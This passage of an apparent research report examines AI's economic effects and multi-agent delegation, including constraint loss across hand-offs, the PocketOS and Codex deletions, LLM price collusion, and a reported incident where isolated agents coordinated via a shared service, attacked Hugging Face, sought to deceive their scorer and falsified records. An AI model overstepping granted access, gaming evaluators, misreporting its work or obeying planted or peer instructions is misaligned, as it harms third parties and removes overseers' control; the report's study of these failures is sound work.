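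Scientists report larger time savings, and their experience illustrates how a weak link works. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026), a September study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, or about 17% of a 40-hour week. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing.

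A laboratory with a longer backlog may still be testing as many ideas as before, or more, and it has a better choice of what to test next. But the figures suggest that a scientist who saves 17% of the working week should not expect 17% more results. The loop in the growth models depends on finished research, so the hours that AI saves are a poor measure of the loop's speed.

### Freelancers and jobs

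AI should affect freelance marketplaces early, because clients can stop ordering work without dismissing anyone. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA tracked 49,610 Upwork freelancers across about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the job categories most exposed to language models, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). In those categories, freelancers' profiles, education, work history and ratings also became less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while price became more useful. This shift is consistent with clients thinking that AI had made freelancers more alike.

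More recent declines have been steeper. The data firm Vollna found that postings on Upwork fell in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3% and the whole market by 19.1%. A fall across nearly the whole market suggests that AI may not be the only cause. But Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, and most of the projects that the best agent could complete in the first round of the Remote Labor Index were also cheap.

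AI creates freelance work too. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that AI-related postings had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than other postings in the same line of work and the same month. Hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher.

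The larger budgets therefore seem to pay mostly for more work. The study does not show that AI caused the larger budgets, because clients with ambitious projects may be more likely to mention AI.

*AI's First Substitution* describes spending data from the finance company Ramp that show firms replacing freelancers with AI at a much lower cost. The country gains from this to the extent that the freelancers find other useful work, so it would gain less if they spent months looking for clients.

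Some of the new output never appears on a marketplace. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) examined more than 800,000 messages from US ChatGPT users and found that 16.8% of work-related messages concerned tasks that belong to another occupation. A shop owner who drafts an advertisement with ChatGPT might otherwise have hired a copywriter, or might not have been able to afford the advertisement at all. AI adds an advertisement to the economy only in the second case, and a count of freelance postings cannot distinguish the two.

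Overall employment data show no clear break. Research by Iscenko and Millet, summarised in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the decline began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The timing fits the rise in interest rates better. In a poll of 1,250 employed adults, described in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), about 3% reported losing a job because of AI, 6% had moved into roles that AI created and 9% had received promotions linked to it. Because the poll covered only people with jobs, it missed anyone who had lost one to AI and not yet found another.

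Employment is an unreliable guide to output. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists reasons why an occupation can survive when AI can do many of its tasks. Customers may want to deal with a person, institutions may need somebody accountable, and lower prices may increase demand so much that an industry hires more people. In that last case, output could rise greatly while the surveys found no job losses.

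## How does control weaken as tasks pass from agent to agent?

The most ordinary way to lose control of agents is through hand-offs between them, even when none is hostile. An instruction passes through several agents before one of them acts, and each agent may drop a requirement or give the next one access it doesn't need.

### Requirements that disappear

Like errors over a long job, small losses accumulate along a chain of hand-offs. If each hand-off keeps 97% of the principal's requirements, five hand-offs keep 0.97⁵, or about 86%, and ten keep 74%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula:

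share lost = 1 − (1 − ε)^k

ε is the share lost at each hand-off, and k is the number of hand-offs. The 3% is only an example, and real losses vary widely. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Li and Wang in which agents had to apply company policy to financial tasks. No policy facts were lost when a single agent did the work, but the loss rate reached 85% when an orchestrator passed the work to subagents.

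A single missing detail can ruin a delegated job. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models build AI agents, an orchestrator had the name of the data field that would hold the contract the finished agent had to review, but left it out of its instructions. The subagent wrote code that looked for the contract under three other names, so the finished agent never received it. Orchestrators lost a detail this way in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), mostly in compliance review, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average, against 0.44 for the rest. The true rate is probably higher, because details that arrived after the subagent had written the code were counted as the subagent's mistakes.

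A requirement that every agent still mentions but none treats as binding is harder to notice than a missing field name, which makes the program fail. Sun, Wang and colleagues studied this problem in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), using 1,296 trials with invented office requests. In each trial, a reviewer correctly detected that something was missing, such as approval to share a document. A second agent wrote the hand-off, and a third, the executor, chose an action after seeing the hand-off but not the full policy. In one example, the second agent called a security review "a formality" that should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

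Executors never took the forbidden action when the hand-off repeated the restriction in full. After a series of summaries, 97.2% of hand-offs had weakened or lost the restriction, and executors took the forbidden action in 31.9% of trials. Hand-offs that left the next agent to sort out the missing approval weakened the restriction less often (76.7%) but led to forbidden actions more often (60.8%), presumably because they turned a prohibition into an optional check. Sun and colleagues chose these distortions in advance and simulated each series of summaries with a single model call. The percentages therefore show how much damage such hand-offs do, but not how often agents write them in practice.

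In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced where along a chain of agents a user's limits are lost. They gave agents 600 office tasks in which the user allowed preparatory work but reserved some actions for later approval. When a limit was weakened or lost, this happened at the first hand-off more than 70% of the time, even with three levels of supervisors. The compounding formula predicts that losses would be spread about evenly across hand-offs. If this pattern holds more widely, a principal who checked only the orchestrator's first instructions could catch most of the losses, and extra levels would distort the user's instructions less than the formula suggests.

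### Access that nobody meant to give

An agent that has lost track of a limit can do harm only if it also has the access to do it. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test copy of the company's system when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it searched for an access token, a kind of password for software, and found one in an unrelated file.

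Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and did not know that it also let its holder delete data at Railway, the company that hosted the database. One command took nine seconds to delete the database and the backups stored with it. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands without an explicit request, but like the system prompts of Kimi's subagents, they did not enforce that limit. The agent's later explanation was that it had guessed the command would affect only the test system, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it.

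Crane posted his account before he knew whether the data could be saved. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive getting involved. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says Railway already offered narrower tokens, but admits that its set-up process steered users towards the broadest kind. He describes the narrower tokens as limiting which projects or environments the holder can reach, whereas Crane had also wanted to limit what the holder could do there.

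PocketOS involved only one agent. When agents delegate, subagents can also inherit access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which an orchestrator gives a subagent a partial description of the task, and the subagent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user. The tool cannot check which limits the user set. Access can also outlast the agent that granted it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that if somebody shuts down a supervising agent, its subagents may keep running unless the stop signal reaches them.

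Users of OpenAI's Codex reported failures in delegation between agents in July 2026. The developer Joey Kudish said GPT-5.6 Sol had finished his task and then started a clean-up he had not requested. The model gave a subagent a wrong or incomplete file path, and the subagent began deleting his home directory, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that a subagent meant to review work deleted most of the investor Matt Shumer's files in a similar way. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI called the deletions "an honest mistake" by the model and said they happened most often when users had given Codex full access without a protective sandbox (quoted in Willison, 2026). A subagent that needs to clear one temporary folder should not have permission to erase a home directory, however careful it is.

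The study by Xu and colleagues has the best measurements of how often agents overstep. In one task, the user asked agents to check supplier payments and prepare a batch, but to issue nothing before approval. The agents still had access to the tool for issuing payments. The table shows averages for five models.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85% | 0.4% |
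| Peers | 86% | 0.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 94% | 2.7% |
| Two levels | 98% | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 99% | 19.8% |

Networks of eight peers had as many workers as the three-level hierarchies but overstepped in less than 1% of tasks, so the number of agents does not explain the increase. A peer that receives the user's request sees the limit in the user's own words, whereas a worker in a hierarchy sees only a supervisor's version. Deeper hierarchies also had more hand-offs and chances to use tools, and Xu and colleagues could not separate these effects from depth itself. Whatever the cause, the third level hardly seems worth adding, since it raised the rate of unauthorised actions by eight percentage points and led to almost no additional completed tasks.

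A better orchestrator helps only if the workers are also better. Hierarchies running only GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 1% of tasks, and those running only the much weaker GPT-5.4 Nano averaged about 9%. When Sol supervised Nano workers, the rate was 24.9%. Teams led by Sol weakened or dropped the user's limit in 45% of runs, against about 1% for teams led by Nano. Workers running Sol usually refrained from the reserved action anyway, but workers running Nano took it more often. Companies have a strong reason to combine an expensive orchestrator with cheap subagents, and testing the expensive model alone would not reveal the problem.

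### Orders that nobody questions

Employees carry out many instructions without wondering whether they make sense. In 1938, the telephone executive Chester Barnard named this range of instructions the zone of indifference. Tomašev and colleagues apply the term to AI agents. A current model's zone includes nearly everything that its safety training and standing instructions don't forbid. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, an order that no longer serves the principal can pass all the way to C because it looks acceptable at every step. If the flight subagent learns from the venue's website that the conference has moved online, it may still buy the ticket because that was its task.

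In part of their experiment, Sun and colleagues tested this kind of obedience by giving 64 hand-offs, most of them damaged, to executors in two different set-ups. The executors took the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. With the same hand-offs and an added instruction to check for authorisation, the rate fell to 1.6%, so the executors could recognise the problem when told to look for it. The 85.2% figure overstates how obedient agents are by default, because the original instructions were to treat the hand-off as authoritative.

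In a related comparison, stating that a requirement remained unmet reduced the rate of forbidden actions only from 81.2% to 73.4%, while adding an explicit stop label reduced it to zero. The executors mostly needed to be told to stop, whereas a careful employee who learned that an approval was missing would probably work out that the document had to wait.

People notice when an agent acts without asking for confirmation, even when its work is good. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. One task was to draft and send an email to a professor. All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. They also rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first on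 a five-point scale, averaging 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. One student wanted a check before the email was sent, even after telling the agent to send it.

Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. They attribute it mainly to the email being irreversible and visible to someone else, because choosing the right file for a graded assignment had higher stakes but didn't produce the same reaction. Students could still check that file before submitting it. But they also rated the email the least successful, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so its quality may explain part of their lower trust.

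Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge ambiguous instructions or ask a person. That is sensible for an email to a professor, but if 781 agents each asked one question, the person would have little reason to delegate.

### Deadlines, consensus and planted text

Agents can also take on aims from each other. In the trials by Sun and colleagues, hand-offs that put a plan or a deadline ahead of the restriction weakened it in 65.3% of cases and led to forbidden actions in 29.2%. For hand-offs that repeated assurances of low risk, the figures were 76.4% and 33.3%. In one example, an expired exception for a different situation became a precedent for going ahead. No agent needed bad intentions, because the executor gave more weight to finishing the plan than to the principal's condition.

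An outsider can exploit the same weakness. Language models receive instructions and information as the same kind of text, so an agent may follow an order planted in a document or on a website. If that agent passes the order on, the next one receives it from a teammate and has less reason to doubt it. Chen and colleagues found that digitally signing the list of requirements cut the rate of unsafe decisions under attack from 69.4% to 9.0% for one small model, but signing could not help when planted text had corrupted the list before it was signed.

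### Who takes the blame

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions. Both accounts are partly right, because the deletion depended on the agent, the token and the missing delay, and no single party controlled all three. The car-rental firms, which had chosen none of these, spent a Saturday reconstructing bookings from payment records and emails.

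A single agent can also make it unclear who within a company is responsible for a mistake. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an agent that explains the parental-leave policy to an employee, calculates the entitlement and files the request. If it gets something wrong, responsibility could lie with human resources, the IT department, compliance or whoever runs the leave process. Francesca Rossi of IBM says that "the only accountable entity is the human being", which is a sound principle but doesn't identify the person accountable.

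The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish fears that the blame will fall on the nearest person. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and a person with little control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system and its makers. An officer who approves a university's travel bookings without being able to reconstruct how they were made could well end up in this position, since the officer's signature would be on every booking if agents sent forty people to the wrong city.

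Experiments on blame support part of this. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when the person's teammate was an AI rather than another human. But *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that participants blamed the user less once the story included the developer, and still held the developer responsible when the AI played the leading part. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites earlier work in which people expected developers to pay more than users for harm that machines caused.

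Together, these results suggest that people blame the operator most when no one else involved is visible. A long chain makes this more likely, because an outsider can easily name the person who signed but may never learn who wrote the orchestrator's prompt or set the subagents' permissions. The claim about long chains is an inference, since the two experiments on blame involved short ones.

Taking choices away from a person does not automatically make anyone else more responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations with six possible responses. For some, a support system limited which responses they could choose. This restriction did not change how responsible participants judged the AI and its developer to be.

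### The principal-agent problem

In the principal-agent problem that economists study, the worker's motives may differ from the employer's, and the employer cannot see everything the worker does or knows. For example, a travel agent on commission may recommend an expensive hotel. The customer can't tell whether the agent failed to look for a cheaper one (hidden action) or found one and kept quiet (hidden information).

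Employers respond by making good work pay. In the simplest model, a worker does the job properly if

p × L ≥ g

where g is what the worker gains by cutting a corner, p is the chance of getting caught and L is what the worker then loses. If skipping the search saves $20 worth of effort and the employer catches one case in ten, the worker must stand to lose at least $200. Monitoring increases p. Bonuses, reputation and the threat of dismissal increase L.

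The part about hidden action and hidden information applies well to AI agents. Mittal and colleagues used a language model to sort 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 accounts of delegated work going wrong. In 10.3% of these, the agent had misreported what it did. One agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user found that one was unchanged. Another 0.6% concerned agents that created unnecessary subagents or gave them too much access. That figure may be low only because users rarely see what subagents do.

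The same study shows that principals miss or forget many failures. Only 36 of the 73 experienced users could recall a specific failure when asked. All 73 then read descriptions of five types of failure, and they recognised the type from experience in about half of the 365 cases. Users also rated the failures they had experienced as easier to notice than those they only thought plausible. This may be because people learn what to look for, but users also cannot report failures they never noticed, so the hardest ones to detect are probably missing from the data.

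Some evidence points to improvement. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of reported failures in which agents ignored instructions or departed from a plan fell from 31.4% to 20.7%, while complaints about wasted time and money grew. The reports came mostly from programmers who chose to post, so the trend may not hold for other work.

The part about motives fits less well. An orchestrator gains nothing by failing to pass on a field name, and the PocketOS agent had no use for an empty storage volume, so higher pay or stronger threats would not have prevented either mistake. An employer also has almost no way to increase L, because a subagent has nothing of its own to lose. Retraining a model is the closest thing to discipline, but it changes later copies after the harm is done. The deposits that Tomašev and colleagues propose would make the company behind the agent pay, and would work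 only as far as that company can control the agent.

Using copies of an AI agent makes testing easier but can make review less reliable. By testing one agent, a firm learns a lot about every other agent with the same model and instructions, whereas interviewing one accountant reveals little about the next. But firms also rely on a second reviewer to catch what the first missed. If two independent reviewers each miss 10% of errors, only 1% get past both. If the second is a copy that misses exactly the same errors, 10% still get through. With real copies, the share falls somewhere in between, because their instructions and the text they have read can differ.

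### Firms have the same faults

People also garble messages, share passwords and obey foolish orders, yet organisations manage these faults well enough to do complex work such as building aircraft. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Diomidis Spinellis argues that much of the resistance to AI delegation looks like a moral panic. His main example is Barings, a 230-year-old bank that collapsed in 1995 after the trader Nick Leeson, who controlled both the trading and the office that recorded it, hid enormous losses. The inquiry criticised managers for failing to separate these duties or act on warnings, but did not conclude that banks should stop delegating. Boeing similarly gave suppliers so much of the work on its 787 that it struggled to coordinate them, and the aircraft was nearly three years late.

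Spinellis is right that some controls work regardless of the delegate's character. A spending limit restrains a careless agent as well as a dishonest clerk. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its website's 48-hour delay on deletions to its programming interface. Had that delay been in place earlier, Crane could have undone the deletion himself, whatever had caused it.

Separating duties among AI agents is only a partial remedy. If one agent proposes payments and another approves them, neither can make a fraudulent or mistaken payment alone, even if both are copies of the same model. But copies may make the same mistake about which payments are legitimate. Similarly, a separate records office would have protected Leeson's employers much less if its staff had thought exactly as he did.

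The comparison with human employees is weakest for safeguards that depend on the delegate's conscience or on having time to react. Spinellis accepts that agents can make thousands of changes before a person completes one, and that agents are less likely than a conscientious employee to object to an instruction or to notice that a formally correct one is absurd. The managers at Barings could have acted on the warnings they had, whereas Crane had nine seconds to react.

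It is not known whether agents lose more along a chain than people do, for example in a university's travel office. Sun and colleagues and Xu and colleagues showed that hierarchies of agents can be worse than a single agent at keeping to limits, but neither group tested human teams on the same tasks.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that authority should never widen as it passes down a hierarchy, much as firms restrict what junior staff may approve. Xu and colleagues tested this directly by having each agent pass on a list of permissions that the next agent could keep or narrow. Unauthorised actions stopped, but the lists blocked up to 54.5% of the tool calls that the work required, because supervisors could not predict what the agents below them would need.

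Checking every action against the user's original request reduced unauthorised actions for every combination of models, though it did not eliminate them, and blocked at most 3.5% of the necessary calls. Software can keep the request and consult it before each action, which few firms could do because a clerk three levels down seldom sees what the customer first asked for.

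## What do groups of agents do that nobody asked for?

Checking every action against the user's request can catch an agent that oversteps its limits. It helps less when every agent stays within its limits and the trouble comes from the combination. In April 2011, two Amazon booksellers used programs that tracked each other's price for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology text. The biologist Michael Eisen watched the price climb and eventually found the book listed at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping, according to Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*

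Two sensible pricing rules can together produce a runaway price. Suppose two programs sell the same book, and one always charges 1% less than the other to get the sale. The other charges 25% more than the first, perhaps because its owner has no copy and would have to buy the rival's to fill an order. Each round of adjustments multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $50 book passes $20 million after 61 rounds.

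Anyone who saw both rules could have predicted the result. Agents built on language models have no such rules to read, so researchers have to run groups of them together and observe what they do.

### A preference that no agent had

Ashery and colleagues published one of the simplest such experiments in *Science Advances* in 2025. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* describes the naming game their agents played. In each round, two randomly selected agents each choose a word from a short list. They gain if the words match and lose if they differ. No agent coordinates the group, but after enough rounds all the agents use the same word.

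Andrea Baronchelli, one of the researchers, writes that a group could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent showed that preference individually. In an invented example, an agent with no history picks name A or name B equally often, so testing such agents one at a time would show no preference. After two agents fail to match, the one that chose B switches 60% of the time and the one that chose A switches 40% of the time. Each failed match therefore adds an A-user to the group 36% of the time and removes one 16% of the time. If a group of ten starts evenly divided, all ten agents end up using A in about 98% of cases.

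The game rewards only agreement, so it doesn't matter to anyone which word becomes the convention. Market conventions, however, leave some people worse off. If hotels' and travellers' agents came to treat non-refundable bookings as normal, a researcher who wanted a refundable room might have to pay more. Baronchelli points out that the researcher would have authorised each bargain, but that nobody would have authorised the terms that became standard across them.

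Agents could settle on customs that nobody chose, as people do, but much faster, and a few popular models might push many separate markets in the same direction. The naming game makes this plausible but doesn't show how strong the effect would be when agents also have money at stake.

### High prices without an agreement

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two agents that set prices for competing firms in a simulated market over many periods. After each period, an agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales, but it was never given the formula that linked them. Each agent was instructed in everyday language to maximize long-term profit, with no mention of colluding, punishing a rival or avoiding price wars. The agents could not exchange messages, and neither was told that its competitor was a computer program.

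Prices quickly settled above the competitive level, the level at which neither firm could gain by changing its price if they competed only once. Small changes in the wording of the instructions made a large difference. A version that repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit led to high prices and brought profits close to what a monopolist who owned both firms would earn. Another version, which mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, also led to high prices, but profits were not as close to the monopoly level.

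To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound a session, replaced the agent's latest written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars taken from another session, and let the agent continue. It then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to answer a rival's low price with low prices of their own for several periods, a reaction that faded over time.

Such a reaction is enough to make a price cut unprofitable. Suppose each firm earns $50 a week while both prices are high. A firm that undercuts its rival earns $90 for one week, after which the rival responds and both earn $20. The cut gains $40 in the first week and loses $30 in every later week, so by the third week the firm is worse off. If the low prices last, leaving the price alone pays whenever

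δ ≥ (90 − 50) / (90 − 20) ≈ 0.57

where δ is how much the firm values a dollar next week compared with a dollar now. An agent with instructions to maximise long-term profit should have a δ close to 1, which may be why repeating that phrase raised prices.

The result held when Fish and colleagues added random noise, made demand unequal, paired different kinds of pricing software and, in a version from August 2026, switched to the newer model GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) similarly found that agents selling several goods divided the market between them. High prices should be harder to maintain in a real market with many sellers, since any seller can cut prices first and customers may look elsewhere.

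Still, some firms are already close to the experimental set-up. Fish and colleagues cite reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite a finding that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster, though this could be partly because growing firms are more likely to buy the software.

Skilled managers behave similarly. In a study by Han, Huffman and Liu, which Fish and colleagues discuss, managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with lower skills undercut competitors and overestimated how profitable that would be. So an agent that avoids price wars may just be competent. But competition authorities usually look for an agreement between firms, and these agents never make one. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, has told companies that "'The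 model did it' is not compliance", but a company that wants to comply may not know which harmless-looking phrase in its prompt is raising prices.

### Worse deals that felt fair

Customers lost in the pricing experiments, but when agents bargain for both sides, the loser may be whoever has the weaker agent. Anthropic tested this with its own staff in December 2025 and reported the results in *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled on the company's Slack for a week without consulting anyone. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and afterwards the employees brought in the snowboards, books and bicycles and exchanged them.

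Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, but only one counted. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Both differences are more than a tenth of the average price of $20.05. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference, so people could not make up for a weaker model with firmer instructions.

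The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is perfectly fair, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Baronchelli's explanation, that people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got, fits an ordinary market better than this one, because the survey showed participants their results from all four versions and asked them to rank them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. The bundles contained different items, and people may care more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

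The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded small sums with colleagues they would see again, so the price gaps may not carry over to other markets. It seems safer to conclude that users' satisfaction is a poor test of how well an agent performs. In a real market, a customer with an agent that gets worse deals would have even less to compare its results with, and might keep paying for it.

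### A message board between isolated agents

In these experiments, researchers put the agents together on purpose, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another. OpenAI published its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. Two employees of METR and the chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research also investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

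OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in its own sealed-off environment, but all of them could download software through one shared service. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible discovered that it could create folders on this service and that other agents could read the folders' names. It asked for help in a folder's name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

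By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and some experimented with falsifying records of what they had done.

The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for data on how OpenAI would score their work and how to deceive the scorer. Within hours of the board's creation, they had found a shortcut that produced the flag for any task, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would read each agent's record and reject a flag obtained that way.

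### Delegation without a principal

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived on the board with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder was running low on budget, so it gave a file of notes to this successor, which Wijk and colleagues call PHASEONE[big]. The successor was soon sending hundreds of assignments to other agents, and it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active.

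A person or company appoints the orchestrators described earlier in this report and gives them tools for creating subagents. PHASEONE[big] had neither the appointment nor the tools. It could only post requests, which agents with their own tasks were free to decline. Its advantages were its predecessor's notes and a long time left to run. Many of the agents that accepted an assignment passed parts of it on, so a delegation chain formed with no principal at the top.

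Wijk and colleagues traced the work of 30 randomly selected agents and found that 9 had received at least one assignment that led back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. PHASEONE[big]'s influence was wide but far from complete. About 90% of assignments came from other agents, and different agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face. PHASEONE[big] sent some agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face and its own task. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest, and the attack continued without it.

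Orders were also only part of the reason agents joined. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each one's apparent motive or motives. The researchers did not check the labels in detail.

| Apparent motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
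| Credentials and computer access for general use | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of these agents had the same problem and had read about the same possible solution. Once an agent confirmed on the morning of 11 July that it was possible to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. They seem to have joined more because of a shared list of discoveries than because of any coordinator.

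The group also developed customs, much as the agents in the naming game did. On 9 July, an agent created a folder as a personal mailbox and announced it, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, after the main board became too crowded to read, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. This time other agents copied it, and by 13 July they had sent more than 19,000 messages through mailboxes. Agents also adopted words such as HOLD, VETO and "owner" to avoid interfering with one another. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, though at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

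### Sacrifices

An agent stopped running as soon as it submitted its answer, so none could learn how the scorer handled its answer. An agent could use the board to get information about the scoring to the others after it had shut down, but this risked disrupting the scoring and making the agent fail its own task. Other experiments risked destroying the program an agent needed to complete its task.

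PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left. One agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to postpone it by two hours. A recruiter replied that the agent had nothing to lose and that the result "saves hundreds". In its reasoning, the agent weighed its remaining budget against its commitment and ended with "We'll honor". Another agent volunteered for a test that might crash its environment, said it would report back, and sent no further messages. The others warned everyone not to repeat the test.

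Many of the volunteers believed they had almost no chance of success to give up, though some of the agents called the sacrifice altruism. These volunteers had already used the shortcut to get the flag and reasoned that the scorer would disqualify them for it. An agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated for longer, then concluded that its prospects were already so poor that a sacrifice was "rational".

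The agent that first proposed reporting on the scorer did the same calculation and reached the opposite answer. As its own submission approached, it estimated that its experiment had a greater than 10% chance of spoiling its result, decided that the group already had enough evidence, and removed the reporting script. Agents also shared discoveries freely even when they gained nothing, which is harder to explain by self-interest, although sharing had little downside for them.

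### Refusals and quarrels

Some agents looked at the board and left. According to OpenAI, one wrote that the break-in was "clearly unethical" and that it would not take part. OpenAI also found agents that took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. But these agents were a minority, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in. Many of those that joined had also noted that attacking an outside company was beyond their task, but this rarely changed what they did.

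In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued, although the sender had no authority to approve this. Similarly, in Sun and colleagues' office experiments, executors acted on hand-offs that put a deadline ahead of a restriction. The Hugging Face case is more serious because the agent had already worked out why it should stop.

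Messages from other agents could also stop an agent from acting. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access but was concerned that this might count as manipulation, so it asked the others to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and it was not sent. Meanwhile, the agents were using stolen credentials to enter the company's servers, so they applied their scruples very unevenly.

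None of them alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another noted that there was no user to notify. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

The collaboration was often clumsy. Agents overwrote each other's files and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and took the silence as approval. Several set off false alarms while testing their own reporting scripts and had to apologise to the board.

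The largest waste came from a mistake that the whole group shared. The agents had read in the public description of ExploitGym that the scorer checks how an agent obtained its flag, but OpenAI's version did not check this. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve any agent's score. A team of people would probably have had someone submit an answer early and wait for the result. These agents could not do that, and each newcomer picked up the mistaken belief along with the useful discoveries.

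### Why the agents behaved this way

OpenAI attributes the incident to several causes that reinforced one another. The first was that some tasks were impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

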